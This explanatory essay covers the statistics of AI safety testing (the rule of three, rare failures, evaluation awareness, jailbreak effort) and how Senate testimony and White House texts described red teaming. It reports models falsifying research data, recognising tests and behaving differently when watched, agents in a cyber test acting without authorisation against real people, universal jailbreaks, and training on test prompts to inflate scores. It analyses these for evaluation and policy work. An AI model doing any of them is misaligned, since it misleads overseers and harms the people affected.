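Random tests can put a number on a clean result. Suppose a model fails on a fraction p of requests. One randomly chosen request goes well with probability 1 − p, and n independent requests all go well with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the largest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with n clean tests, set this probability to 5 per cent:

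(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, which leaves

p ≈ 3/n.

Statisticians call this 95 per cent upper bound the rule of three. The bank's limit of one leak in 1,000 conversations, after 3,000 without a leak, is an example.

| Clean tests | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this allows in 10 million similar requests |
|---|---|---|
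| 100 | 3% | 300,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 300 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% (one in a million) | 10 |

A developer who has run 3,000 tests without a failure can't rule out a failure rate of 0.1 per cent, or 10,000 failures in 10 million requests, though the true rate could be far lower or even zero. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take about 3 million tests without a failure. A rate of 0.1 per cent would be excellent for a chatbot that sometimes gets a date wrong, but alarming if each failure helped someone to make a weapon.

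Apollo's work on Astra shows how easily a small test can miss a real failure. In one simulated research task, the model falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs. At that rate, a team that stopped after 100 runs would have had an 84 per cent chance of seeing no falsification, and a team that stopped after 1,000 would still have had about an 18 per cent chance.

Apollo also ran the task 20,000 times with prompts that explained the harm that inaccurate data would do, and Astra produced no false labels. The rule of three puts the failure rate with those prompts below 0.015 per cent. The result sets no limit on the rate for other tasks, or for the same task without the explanation.

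### When the bound does not hold

The bound holds only if the tests are drawn from the same mix of requests that the model will get in use. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) analyses what happens when a feature that triggers failures is rare in testing but common in deployment. Suppose a model always fails when a request contains a certain kind of document, which appears in one test in 10,000 but in one real request in 20. There is a 74 per cent chance that none of 3,000 tests contains the document. In that case, the tester would report an upper bound of 0.1 per cent on the failure rate, but the model would fail on 5 per cent of real requests.

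Tests built from real usage reduce this problem. OpenAI took 54,218 tasks that its staff had given to its coding agent, Codex, and simulated how Astra would have handled the next step. An automated monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 of the tasks, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI treats this mainly as evidence about use inside the company, because outside customers use the model differently.

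The tests must also be independent. Three thousand variations on one prompt tell a tester much less than 3,000 unrelated ones.

The bound can also be sound for ordinary customers but useless for predicting how often attackers will succeed, because attackers search for failures. If each attempt at a forbidden request has a 0.1 per cent chance of working, someone who makes 1,000 independent attempts has a 63 per cent chance of at least one success. In practice, attackers learn from each refusal, and once they find a method that works, they can publish it for others to copy.

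Finally, the system has to stay the same. Apollo tested a "near-final" version of Astra. On 29 September, less than four weeks after release, OpenAI added an appendix to the system card about "dots", always-on agents powered by Astra. Even when the model has not changed, an agent that works continuously meets situations that a test of single conversations would not include. If the developer retrains the model, the count of clean tests should, strictly speaking, restart from zero.

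### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave differently if it detects that it is being tested. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warned that models were more often distinguishing tests from real deployment and exploiting loopholes in evaluations. Dangerous capabilities could then go unnoticed until after release.

Researchers call this evaluation awareness. They can measure it by showing a model records of tests and of real use and asking which are which. *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (2026) cites experiments by Needham and colleagues in which models scored well above chance, even after the researchers removed explicit clues. To see whether a model thinks about testing without being asked, researchers search its written reasoning for remarks about being tested.

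Apollo found such remarks in 41.1 per cent of Astra's test runs at a high reasoning setting and 50.6 per cent at the maximum. The older GPT-5.5 made them in 27.7 per cent of runs at the high setting. Apollo gave this awareness as its other reason for caution, and concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment.

If Astra always behaved well when it recognised a test, and always said so in writing when it recognised one, a recognition rate of 50.6 per cent would leave about 1,480 of 3,000 clean tests that still counted. The upper bound would double to 0.2 per cent, which would be tolerable. But a model can recognise a test without writing anything about it, and nobody knows how many tests to discount for that.

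Anthropic faced this problem with Claude Haiku 4.5 in October 2025. In a passage of the system card that Willison (2025) quoted, the company declined to publish full results from scenarios designed to tempt the model into blackmail and other crimes. The model often said it was being tested. Because the suite consisted of many similar versions of three scenarios, Anthropic expected that the model had also recognised the tests it did not comment on, so the company did not trust the results to reflect how the model would behave in real situations.

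A test can still be representative when the model suspects it is being tested. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) distinguishes suspicion caused by the task from suspicion caused by the surroundings. If a task looks like an exam question but real users send the same sort of task, the model will be just as suspicious in real use. Clues that exist only in the test, such as an unconvincing fake company, make the test less representative.

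In the simulated Codex tasks, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested 9.6 per cent of the time, compared with 0.76 per cent in the original records, which came from a mix of other models. When OpenAI left out every task in which either Astra or GPT-5.6 Sol had shown such awareness, Astra still had about 57 per cent fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than Sol. This advantage did not come from tests Astra openly recognised, though recognising tests without saying so could still have contributed.

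Awareness of being tested can make a model look worse as well as better. Astra often considered that UK AISI's hacking exercise might be a simulation, which it was. If Astra attacked outside targets only when it correctly judged that it was in a simulation, the 60 bad runs would be much weaker evidence of what it would do in the real world. UK AISI was still investigating this when OpenAI published the findings.

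Real incidents make this explanation less reassuring. In some earlier incidents, models from other companies wrongly described parts of their environment as simulated before acting outside their permissions. UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work* reports a 2026 incident in which agents in one of its own routine cyber tests took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. Anthropic now rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as "low" rather than "very low". Its August 2026 Risk Report attributes the change to greater uncertainty after disclosures of incidents in cyber evaluations.

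### Forecasting failures too rare to see

The rule of three uses very little of what a test can reveal, because it counts only whether each attempt broke the model. A prompt that would work once in 500 tries, but didn't during the test, counts the same as one that would never work. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates how close each prompt came to breaking the model.

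For each prompt, they measured the probability p that the model would give the harmful answer. They did this by sampling many answers or, more cheaply, by reading the probabilities that the model itself assigns to words. They then converted each p into a score,

ψ = −log(−log p),

and looked only at the ten highest scores. Statistical theory about extreme values suggests that, among the riskiest prompts, the logarithm of the share of prompts scoring above ψ is close to a straight line. If ψ is now the score that only one prompt in n exceeds, then

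log(1/n) = aψ + b,

where a and b are numbers estimated from the test. Extending the line to a larger n gives a forecast for the most dangerous prompt in a larger collection.

In practice, −log p for the worst prompt shrinks by the same factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. Take an invented case in which the riskiest prompt in 100 works once in 10,000 tries and the riskiest in 1,000 works once in 1,000. The factor is then 0.75, and the forecast continues like this:

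| Number of prompts | Chance that the riskiest one works on a single try |
|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1,000 (measured) | 1 in 1,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 1 in 180 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1 in 49 |

A tester who tried each of the 1,000 prompts once would probably have seen no failures, and would have had no warning of what the last row shows.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances, mainly using Claude 3 and 3.5 models. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86 per cent of the forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true value. Across a range of test sizes, 72 per cent of forecasts for the single riskiest prompt were that close. The method underestimated that prompt's risk 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler statistical method. Underestimates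 are more dangerous than overestimates because they give a developer false confidence.

Predicting an event that hasn't happened yet to within a factor of ten is impressive, though the margin is wide. The result is still a forecast, not a guarantee. It depends on ten prompts and on the line staying straight, and the researchers tested it only up to deployments 1,000 times larger than the test. They also drew the test and deployment prompts from the same source and assumed that attackers do not adapt. The method therefore accounts for growth in the number of requests, but not for changes in what people ask or for a model that recognises tests.

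### Measuring the effort to break a model

In all six exercises that Feffer and colleagues studied, red teaming revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic tests seemed to have missed. The developer can then work on the fault before an attacker uses it. This is useful even if nobody knows what other faults remain.

Red teams can also record how much effort it took to break a model. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, compares two models released six months apart. For both, the institute's experts found a universal jailbreak for questions about biological misuse, meaning one that works across many kinds of malicious request. This took 10 minutes with a publicly known method for the first model, and over seven hours with a new method for the second. Both models would fail a pass/fail test, even though the second took about 40 times as long to break.

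Progress was uneven. UK AISI had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested, and basic, widely available methods still worked on some recent models. A model with strong defences against biological misuse could be much easier to jailbreak on other subjects. More capable models were not noticeably more resistant, and the institute attributed most of the difference between models to how much work developers had put into defences.

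Results from 2026 are similar. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that UK AISI's experts found a universal jailbreak for the safeguards against malicious hacking in OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied for the test. In February, UK AISI also introduced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. The safeguards that took an expert seven hours to break in 2025 may therefore give less protection now.

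Developers also track resistance across versions. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Such comparisons can overstate the newer model's improvement. For the fixed jailbreak tests in the system card, OpenAI used prompts designed to break earlier models, so it expected those models to do worse. To check that Astra had not just learned to resist familiar attacks, OpenAI took half the prompts from an automated attacker that was not used to produce the training data.

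Reporting how long a particular team needed to cause a particular failure is more informative than stating that a developer red-teamed its model. That time is an upper limit on the difficulty, since a luckier or more skilled attacker might be faster. A fair comparison of two versions requires testers with similar skills, tools and access, and the same definition of success. Otherwise, a rise from 10 minutes to seven hours could mean that the second team was less skilled.

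## What Congress was told in hearings

When AI executives testified to the US Senate in 2023, they mostly described human feedback training and red teaming as work their companies had done, and they included real caveats. They gave much less evidence of how well it had worked. OpenAI's most precise figure, a refusal rate above 99 per cent, does not appear in the text of the pages its chief executive cited as the source. By September 2024, one senator was recalling a private conversation about red teams as an assurance that the teams would prevent serious harm.

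These statements come from three hearings, held over sixteen months, of the Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law. Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, chaired the subcommittee, and Josh Hawley was its senior Republican. This is a small sample, and witnesses before other committees or in later hearings may have spoken differently.

### Altman on paper and in person

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, testified on 16 May 2023, two months after the company released GPT-4. Altman (2023), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, described the company's methods under the heading "AI Safety Practices". Before each release, OpenAI tests the model, gets feedback from outside experts, improves the model's behaviour with techniques such as RLHF, and sets up safety and monitoring systems. OpenAI spent more than six months evaluating, testing and improving GPT-4.

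Most of the written claims are easy to sort:

| Altman's wording | Kind of statement |
|---|---|
| OpenAI "conducts extensive testing" before each release | Activity |
| It makes "significant efforts to ensure safety is built into our systems" | Activity, though a quick reader could take it for an assurance |
| Red teaming "helped us to better understand potential usage risks" | Activity, with a modest claim about what OpenAI learned |
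| Training and other measures "empirically reduced the likelihood" of harmful or inaccurate content | Evidence, without a figure |
| GPT-4 refuses to produce disallowed content "more than 99% of the time" | Evidence, with a figure |

Altman added that the models could still sometimes produce disallowed or inaccurate content, and that OpenAI could not anticipate every abuse or failure before release.

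Altman's spoken opening statement was shorter and less careful than the written testimony. In the official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), Altman replaced outside experts' "feedback" with "detailed reviews and independent audits" and called the monitoring systems "robust". Altman left out RLHF, the 99 per cent figure and the admission that GPT-4 sometimes produced disallowed content, and said instead that GPT-4 was more likely to refuse harmful requests than any other widely deployed model of similar capability. That claim can be checked against evidence, since a rival with a better refusal rate would make it false, but Altman didn't name a rival or a test.

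Calling something an audit claims much more than calling it feedback, because people expect an auditor to check a company against a standard and report independently. OpenAI had asked more than 50 experts to probe GPT-4, and the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, had done a preliminary evaluation of whether the model could act autonomously. Either could be called an independent audit only on a generous reading.

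Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who testified alongside Altman, told the senators that "we cannot remotely guarantee" that current systems are safe. Blumenthal asked whether independent laboratories should publish scorecards for AI models, and Altman called it a great idea. The first six senators to question the witnesses asked mostly about jobs, elections, copyright and liability, and none asked what OpenAI's own tests had measured.

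Senator Amy Klobuchar's office tested ChatGPT by asking it for a tweet about long lines at a polling place in Bloomington, Minnesota, and where voters should go instead. ChatGPT invented an address. Altman replied that the model refuses some requests, that OpenAI has usage policies, and that its monitoring can detect someone who produces many such tweets. He described the safeguards in general but did not explain why they had missed this tweet.

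### Looking for the 99 per cent

Altman's footnote for the refusal rate cites pages 22 to 24 of OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, dated 23 March 2023. OpenAI has since revised the card, and the current version mentions DALL·E 3, an OpenAI image generator released later that year. Page numbers in this version are 40 higher, an offset that fits Altman's other page references, so the cited pages are now 62 to 64.

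The text of those pages does not mention a 99 per cent refusal rate. The most likely source is a bar chart comparing GPT-4 with two older models on "a challenging set of prompts". It shows how often each model behaved incorrectly when prompts asked for disallowed content, such as advice on committing crimes, or raised sensitive subjects, such as medical advice. Altman's figure would follow if GPT-4's bar for disallowed prompts were below 1 per cent, but neither the caption nor the surrounding text gives the bar's value or the number of prompts.

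Another result on the same pages would also produce a number above 99. GPT-4 produced toxic text 0.73 per cent of the time on RealToxicityPrompts, a public dataset of 100,000 sentence fragments from the web, so 99.27 per cent of its output was not toxic. If this was the source, the testimony misdescribed it, because continuing a fragment without toxic text is not the same as refusing a request.

The cited pages also state that GPT-4 responded to requests for disallowed content 82 per cent less often than GPT-3.5, a figure that Altman repeated in a passage on children's safety. If this figure came from the same test as the 99 per cent, GPT-4's failure rate would be 0.18 times that of GPT-3.5. Since GPT-4 failed less than 1 per cent of the time, GPT-3.5 would have failed less than about 5.6 per cent of the time (1/0.18) and refused at least 94 per cent of the requests. Cutting failures by about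 four-fifths is an achievement, but a senator who read only "99%" might not have guessed that the previous model already scored so well.

OpenAI analysed both "GPT-4-early", an early version with minimal safety measures, and "GPT-4-launch", the version it released. The chart's caption refers to GPT-4-launch, so if the refusal rate came from that chart, it describes the released version. The outside red-teamers had worked on earlier versions, including precursors of GPT-4-launch. In his testimony, Altman reported their work and the refusal rate a few sentences apart without mentioning the difference in versions.

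It is also unclear from the testimony which requests the 99 per cent covers. For its internal evaluations, OpenAI wrote prompts meant to draw out content such as hate speech and self-harm advice, and used software and people to judge the replies. It designed and tested its safeguards mostly in English. A test with deliberately challenging prompts might understate how well GPT-4 handled blunt requests from ordinary users, but still greatly overstate how well it would resist a determined attacker. OpenAI acknowledged in the card that its training had not fully solved jailbreaks.

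The claim includes a property (refusing disallowed requests) and a strength (more than 99 per cent), but no conditions, and its basis can't be matched to a stated result. The figure may well be accurate, but a 1 per cent failure rate would still mean 100,000 failures in ten million such requests.

OpenAI was blunter in the card than in the testimony. It wrote that its models were "still quite brittle" after RLHF, and that its red teaming was not a comprehensive evaluation of all possible risks. In a footnote, it said it was looking for clearer terms than "red team", partly "to avoid false assurances". Altman used the term in his Senate testimony two months later.

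### The tests a model has to pass

Senator Chris Coons told Altman that the fundamental question was how OpenAI decides whether a model is safe enough to deploy. After the hearing, Senator John Kennedy asked in writing for a specific list of tests a model must pass before release. Kennedy's was probably the best question anyone put to Altman, because such a list would have set a standard rather than only described activities.

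In *Questions for the Record*, Altman (2023) did not provide a list, but wrote that new models undergo extensive testing, while small changes to existing models go through only some of the tests. A safety board gives extra scrutiny to models likely to have much greater or more novel capabilities. Sometimes OpenAI sets a numerical target, such as refusing a certain percentage of requests in a risk category. At other times it judges whether its understanding of the risk, based on red teaming and expert advice, has "converged" to a reasonably stable point that it believes is sufficiently safe.

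This seems to be a candid description of practice in 2023, but it commits OpenAI to very little as a standard. Altman named no test, no pass mark and nobody outside the company who could overrule its judgement, and he called the description a snapshot of a process under constant refinement. Nothing in his answer to Kennedy would have prevented OpenAI from releasing the sycophantic GPT-4o update in 2025.

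Convergence is also an odd measure of safety. Red-teamers may stop finding new problems because they have found nearly all of them or because they have run out of ideas. They could also converge on the conclusion that a model is dangerous, so the safety judgment depends on the second half of the standard, the company's belief that the stable point is safe enough.

A company could make the idea more precise by estimating the chance that the next failure will be of a new kind. If red-teamers have recorded 200 failures, and 10 of these are of a kind seen only once, the Good–Turing formula, a standard statistical estimate, puts that chance at about 10/200, or 5 per cent. If the total later reaches 400 failures, with only two of a kind seen once, the estimate falls to 0.5 per cent, and an outsider with access to the records could check it. The estimate would hold only while similar testers kept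 searching in the same way, because a team with a new attack could find a new family of failures right away.

Altman's written answers also contain a passing assurance of safety. He supported licences for future models likely to be more capable than "models that have been previously shown to be safe". Since GPT-4 was OpenAI's most advanced model at the time, the phrase suggests that GPT-4 or its predecessors had been shown to be safe. The system card does not support that, because OpenAI wrote in it that "many risks still remain". Altman did enclose the card with his answers for the Senate record, so senators had access to its caveats.

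### Reasonable safeguards

Senator Dick Durbin asked what a liability law for AI should contain. Altman suggested dividing responsibility among developers, companies that build on their models, and users, based on the choices each controls. A court would consider whether the developer had "developed reasonable safeguards" and stated which uses it allowed, and whether the user had broken those rules or worked around the safeguards.

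Courts already ask whether people took reasonable care, so the proposal isn't strange. Altman also warned that too lax a law would let companies profit at society's expense. But the proposal could turn safety training and red teaming into a legal defence, and its strength would depend on what "reasonable" means. If someone jailbreaks a chatbot in ten minutes and uses its advice to hurt a neighbour, the developer could argue that the user deliberately overcame its safeguards. The neighbour could argue that safeguards which last ten minutes aren't reasonable. The developer would win if the court looked only at whether it had done the usual training and testing, but might lose if the court looked at how well the safeguards held up.

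Senator Lindsey Graham used a ladder as a comparison at the May hearing, saying that if it doesn't work, you can sue the people who made it. In July, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, sharply questioned the value of stating which uses are allowed for models that anyone can download. Russell imagined a company selling enriched uranium in supermarkets with a notice telling customers not to keep too much of it in one place, and argued that nobody would think the notice absolved the company.

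### Amodei on tests that turn out wrong

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, testified on 25 July 2023. Near the start of *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D.* (2023), he gave constitutional AI and red teaming as examples of the company's safety research. He wrote that Claude 2, which Anthropic had just launched in the United States, put many of these "safety innovations" into practice, but immediately conceded that the measures were "still far from perfect".

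The passage on biological weapons contains both an apparent assurance and a more accurate claim. Anthropic and outside biosecurity experts had spent six months studying whether language models could help people misuse biology, and found that models could fill in some of the difficult steps, though incompletely and unreliably. Anthropic then introduced mitigations "to ensure our currently deployed AI system is not misused" for this purpose. In the next sentence, Amodei said more accurately that training with constitutional AI had made the models "less likely" to respond to potentially harmful requests. He gave no rate, and "less likely" is about as strong a claim as such training can support.

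Amodei was clearer when he spoke at the hearing. According to *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2023), a lightly edited record of the hearing, Blumenthal asked about threats to elections, and Amodei mentioned that Claude's principles include not generating misinformation. He added that setting out principles "doesn't mean the model will follow the principles", which is a good short account of what constitutional AI can't guarantee.

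Blumenthal introduced Anthropic by repeating the company's own description of its goal, AI that is "helpful, honest, and harmless". Hawley later said he wasn't sure what it meant to tell a model not to produce misinformation, and asked whether Anthropic also told it not to help massive companies make a profit. After Amodei described the training process, Hawley objected that what counts as ethical depends on who controls the technology. His objection is a serious challenge to the choice of principles, but it also moved the discussion on before anyone asked how often Claude followed them.

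Amodei's written testimony proposed an outcome requirement, under which models would have to pass tests "according to certain standards" before deployment. The safety requirements Altman had proposed in May included internal and external tests before release and publication of the results, but a company could meet those two duties and still release a model with terrible results. Amodei acknowledged that his proposal might slow AI development substantially and that this might be necessary. He put biological, cyber and radiological misuse first among the subjects to test, but left others to set the pass marks.

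Amodei acknowledged that the tests AI models would be required to pass did not work very well. The science of testing AI was "in its infancy", far behind that of testing cars and aircraft, and developers could not easily find everything a model might do wrong without releasing it widely. Amodei therefore asked Congress to fund research on measurement, warning that regulation without it would be a "rubber stamp". Amodei also expected that a model would at some point, perhaps repeatedly, pass its tests and then turn out to be unsafe, so regulators would need a way to recall it.

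Blumenthal then asked about the quality of red teaming, which hardly any other senator did at these hearings. Anthropic had worked for months with leading biosecurity experts, but Blumenthal recalled hearing that another company had basically used graduate students, and he asked whether the law should set qualifications for testers. Amodei agreed that testers needed a very high level of expertise, but thought it more important that the rules could change as people learned which tests worked. Blumenthal concluded that red teaming showed why vague voluntary commitments, like those the White House had announced the previous Friday, were not enough. Setting qualifications for testers would still be a process requirement, but a much better one than simply requiring red teaming.

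### Best efforts and mathematical guarantees

At the same hearing, Russell told senators that the field had not solved the problem of control, and that promising approaches should offer "mathematical guarantees rather than just sort of best effort guarantees". Russell cited nuclear power as an example of progress. As Russell remembered it, designers once had to show that a major core accident would happen no more than once in 10,000 years, and the requirement later tightened to once in a million years and then once in ten million. Each requirement set a numerical limit on an outcome. Russell attributed the improvement to real scientific understanding of materials and designs, but thought the understanding of AI was in its "infant stages".

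Russell also proposed removing from the market any system that broke certain rules, for instance by helping terrorists build biological weapons, until its developer could demonstrate that it would never do so again. Probably no developer of today's large models could demonstrate that. Russell seemed to accept this, arguing that companies would have a strong incentive to understand their systems or redesign them. In the meantime, a rule worded that way might keep a useful product off the market because of one failure that its developer had made extremely rare but could not rule out.

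Russell also wanted a more modest formal guarantee, that a chatbot would be "oblivious", meaning that it forgets a conversation completely once it is over. Much of that depends on the ordinary software that stores and deletes conversations, which engineers can check far more easily than what a language model will say.

Yoshua Bengio, who later led the *International AI Safety Report*, told the senators that current methods were "not demonstrably safe" and called for much more research. Someone could accept that safety had not been demonstrated and still think a particular model was safe. Bengio also estimated that good regulation might make a rogue AI a hundred times less likely, without bringing the risk to zero. Bengio called this a calculation but did not show the working, so the figure is even harder to check than Altman's 99 per cent.

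### "How much is enough?"

On 17 September 2024, the subcommittee heard from people who had left AI companies. In *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2024), Blumenthal begins by recalling a private meeting at which Altman gave an assurance that "safeguards, red teams, all kinds of guardrails" would prevent the dangers they had discussed. Altman had not given such a strong assurance in his public testimony. Without a record of the private meeting, it is unclear whether he made that promise or Blumenthal remembered a list of activities as a promise.

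Hawley took the better approach of reading Altman's spoken testimony, including the line about independent audits, aloud to Helen Toner of CSET, who had served on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023. He asked whether the description was accurate. Toner thought the company's activities could accurately be described that way. "The question is how much is enough?" she continued, and who decides, and under what incentives. Altman's account could therefore be true about OpenAI's activities without establishing that the public was safe. When Hawley asked directly whether OpenAI was doing enough, Toner said it depended on how fast the technology advanced, and that she would have serious concerns if the company's most aggressive predictions were right.

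Toner also gave examples of safety processes that had not constrained companies. OpenAI and Microsoft had set up a joint deployment safety board, but according to public reports, Microsoft released GPT-4 to tens of thousands of users in India without the board's approval. Before GPT-4o launched in 2024, people inside OpenAI worried that the company could not fully carry out the safety work it had promised.

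Toner was equally sceptical of companies that argued for delaying regulation because the science was immature. Toner sarcastically paraphrased them as admitting that they had no good way to make sure their systems wouldn't cause massive harm, while promising to be "extra, extra safe". Amodei had treated the same immaturity as a reason to regulate, and had asked for tests, funding and recalls.

William Saunders, who had worked on alignment at OpenAI for three years, correctly told the subcommittee that human feedback training will not be enough for systems that can manipulate their supervisors or hide misbehaviour until after release, because people reward a model when it *appears* to be doing the right thing. He credited OpenAI with pioneering some tests for dangerous capabilities, but said it had repeatedly put speed of deployment ahead of rigour. He wanted the law to require third-party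 tests before and after release, with the results shared.

Margaret Mitchell, a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face and formerly at Google, compared training a model to baking without a recipe. A baker knows roughly what another egg will do to a cake, but developers have no comparable science of how training data affect a model's answers. When Senator Alex Padilla asked what success would look like for the government's new agreements to test models from OpenAI and Anthropic, Mitchell hoped for rigorous results in specific kinds of use. Mitchell said large companies have an incentive to report that their systems work well "without really breaking down what that means", including when people can and can't use them.

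## Executive orders and voluntary commitments

In the US government's 2023 texts on AI safety, the short summaries sound more certain than the full documents. The full text of the commitments that seven companies made to the White House that July describes red teaming as an unfinished science that can leave flaws undiscovered. The fact sheet announcing the commitments lists the same testing under a heading about ensuring that products are safe. Executive Order 14110 and its fact sheet differ in much the same way. Later initiatives promise less, but as of early December 2026, none specifies a level of safety that a model has to reach.

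### The July 2023 commitments

The voluntary commitments that Blumenthal thought too vague came out on 21 July 2023, four days before Amodei's testimony. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed them. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* contains the full text of the eight commitments, and its *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) is a shorter fact sheet written for the announcement.

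| | Full text | Fact sheet |
|---|---|---|
| Heading above the testing | "Safety" | "Ensuring Products are Safe Before Introducing Them to the Public" |
| State of the science | Evaluations, including red teaming, are "an open area of scientific inquiry" | No mention |
| Remaining flaws | Weaknesses may remain "even after robust red-teaming" | "Some issues may persist even after an AI system is released" |
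| Models covered | Only models more powerful than any then released | "Their AI systems", with no limit |
| Test results | Companies will publish the results of adversarial testing | No mention |

The fact sheet omits the admission about the science and weakens the one about remaining flaws. The full text says that flaws can get past the red team. The fact sheet says that flaws persist after release, and that a reporting mechanism then allows people to find and fix them quickly. Most readers already know that software has bugs, but they don't learn from the fact sheet that the promised testing can miss them.

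The July commitments on particular models applied only to models more powerful than any then on the market, and listed GPT-4 and Claude 2 as examples of what a new model had to exceed. When the red-teaming promise was announced, it therefore covered no product that anyone could use. A company that trailed the leaders could also have released a new model without red-teaming it and still kept the promise.

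Eight more companies signed in September 2023. Their version, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*, applies the promise to models more powerful than the company's own best model. This is a better rule, and the text retains both caveats about red teaming. But a minor update to an existing model, like the one that made ChatGPT sycophantic in 2025, would probably still fall outside the promise.

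In the July text, the promise to publish test results came closest to a request for evidence. Unfortunately, officials left it out of the fact sheet, where they mentioned reports on capabilities, limitations and suitable uses but not on test results.

The announcement's confusion of testing with safety had already begun on the White House cover page of the full text. The cover page says that companies have a duty to make sure their products are safe before release, and "that means testing the safety and capabilities of their AI systems". Testing is a necessary part of that duty, but a company could test its model, find it dangerous and publish the results, and it would have done everything on the cover page's list without making the model safe.

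The Associated Press (2023) was slightly more careful. It described the commitments to product safety as "meant to ensure" that products are safe, a wording that presents safety as the aim.

### From "will help ensure" to "will ensure"

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 three months later. The order, as printed in the Federal Register, is again worded more modestly than the White House fact sheet, *President Biden Issues Executive Order on Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023).

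| | Executive order | Fact sheet |
|---|---|---|
| Effect | Testing and evaluations "will help ensure" that systems function as intended | The measures "will ensure AI systems are safe, secure, and trustworthy" |
| Timing | Testing includes monitoring after deployment | Safety comes "before companies make them public" |
| NIST's task | Write guidelines, with the aim of promoting consensus standards | "Set the rigorous standards" for red teaming "to ensure safety before public release" |
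| Results to report | Relevant tests based on NIST's guidance or, until that exists, tests for certain listed dangers | "All red-team safety tests" |

Omitting "help" turns a claim about contributing to an outcome into a claim about guaranteeing it. A seat belt, for example, helps ensure that a driver survives a crash but can't guarantee it. The "measures" in the fact sheet are also poorly suited to ensuring anything, since they consist of telling the government about a training run and sending it the test results, which doesn't change the model.

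Most of the omissions in the table can reasonably be defended, because a press office can't fit every qualification from a 36-page order into a summary, and many readers will take "will ensure" as a politician's statement of ambition. This defence doesn't explain leaving out "help", because including it would have added only one word.

The order's wording is also loose in places. Section 4.2(a) introduces the reporting duty with the purpose "to ensure and verify the continuous availability of safe, reliable, and effective AI". The duty is based on the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over industry for national defence, and this probably explains the word "availability". "Verify" is a strong word for a section that mostly requires companies to report information about themselves.

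### Reporting the results without having to pass

Section 4.2(a) required the Secretary of Commerce to collect information from companies developing "dual-use foundation models", roughly, large general-purpose models that could seriously threaten security or public health. The companies had to report their training plans, who held the model's weights, how they protected those weights, how the model performed in red-team tests, and any measures they had taken to meet safety objectives. Until Commerce set its own criteria, the duty applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences.

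This section set a process requirement and did not require a good result. If a company's red team had got usable instructions for making a dangerous virus, the company could have reported that, listed any measures it had taken or said there were none, and released the model without breaking the reporting duty. The requirement was still more useful than a rule that merely told companies to red-team, because officials would have learned what the testers found and could have considered using other powers.

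Executive Order 14110 gives an unfortunate example of the safety measures a company might describe: "mitigations to improve performance on these red-team tests". Red teaming is a search for faults, but this wording treats it more like a test on which a company should raise its score, and the easiest way to do that is to train the model on the test prompts.

Suppose 5 in 100 dangerous requests get past a model's safeguards, and the red team has found prompts representing two-fifths of the ways this happens. The developer trains the model until it refuses every one of those prompts. If the training fixes only those kinds of failure, the real failure rate drops from 5 to 3 in 100. But when the same test is repeated, the model goes from failing every prompt to passing every prompt. An official who saw only the second set of results would think the problem was gone. Kutasov and colleagues later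 found a version of this effect when training on close copies of a test improved results on that test but not on separate audits.

The drafters mentioned strengthening "overall model security" in the same sentence, so they wanted more than good test results. Requiring companies to describe their mitigations also gave officials a chance to ask whether a developer had trained on the test. But companies tend to work on what gets measured, and of these two goals, only test performance is reported as a number.

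The interim rule created a second bad incentive. Until NIST finished its guidance, companies had to report the results of any red-team testing they had done on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, self-replication and a few other subjects. A company that had never checked whether its model could help with biological weapons had nothing to report on the subject, so the most thorough testers would have sent the most alarming reports.

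Under section 3(k) of the order, models counted as dual-use "even if they are provided to end users with technical safeguards" meant to block the dangerous abilities. Models also counted if someone could easily modify them to perform well at dangerous tasks. A developer therefore couldn't avoid the reporting duty by pointing to its safety training. This choice was ahead of much of the discussion at the time. The fine-tuning experiments by Guo and colleagues and UK AISI's universal jailbreaks later supported it by showing that the dangerous abilities were still present under the safeguards.

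The order also directed the Department of Energy to develop its own tools for evaluating whether models could produce nuclear, biological or chemical threats. These tools would have made the government less dependent on companies' own accounts.

President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, less than fifteen months after Biden signed it. The companies' voluntary commitments remained in place.

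### Did the companies keep their commitments?

The most thorough check of whether companies kept their commitments is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* by Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025). They broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and applied them to the 15 companies that signed in 2023 and to Apple, which signed in July 2024. A company got a point for each question if its own public documents, up to 31 December 2024, showed that it had done what the question asked. Two researchers independently scored all 480 pairs of company and question, and the whole team settled the disagreements.

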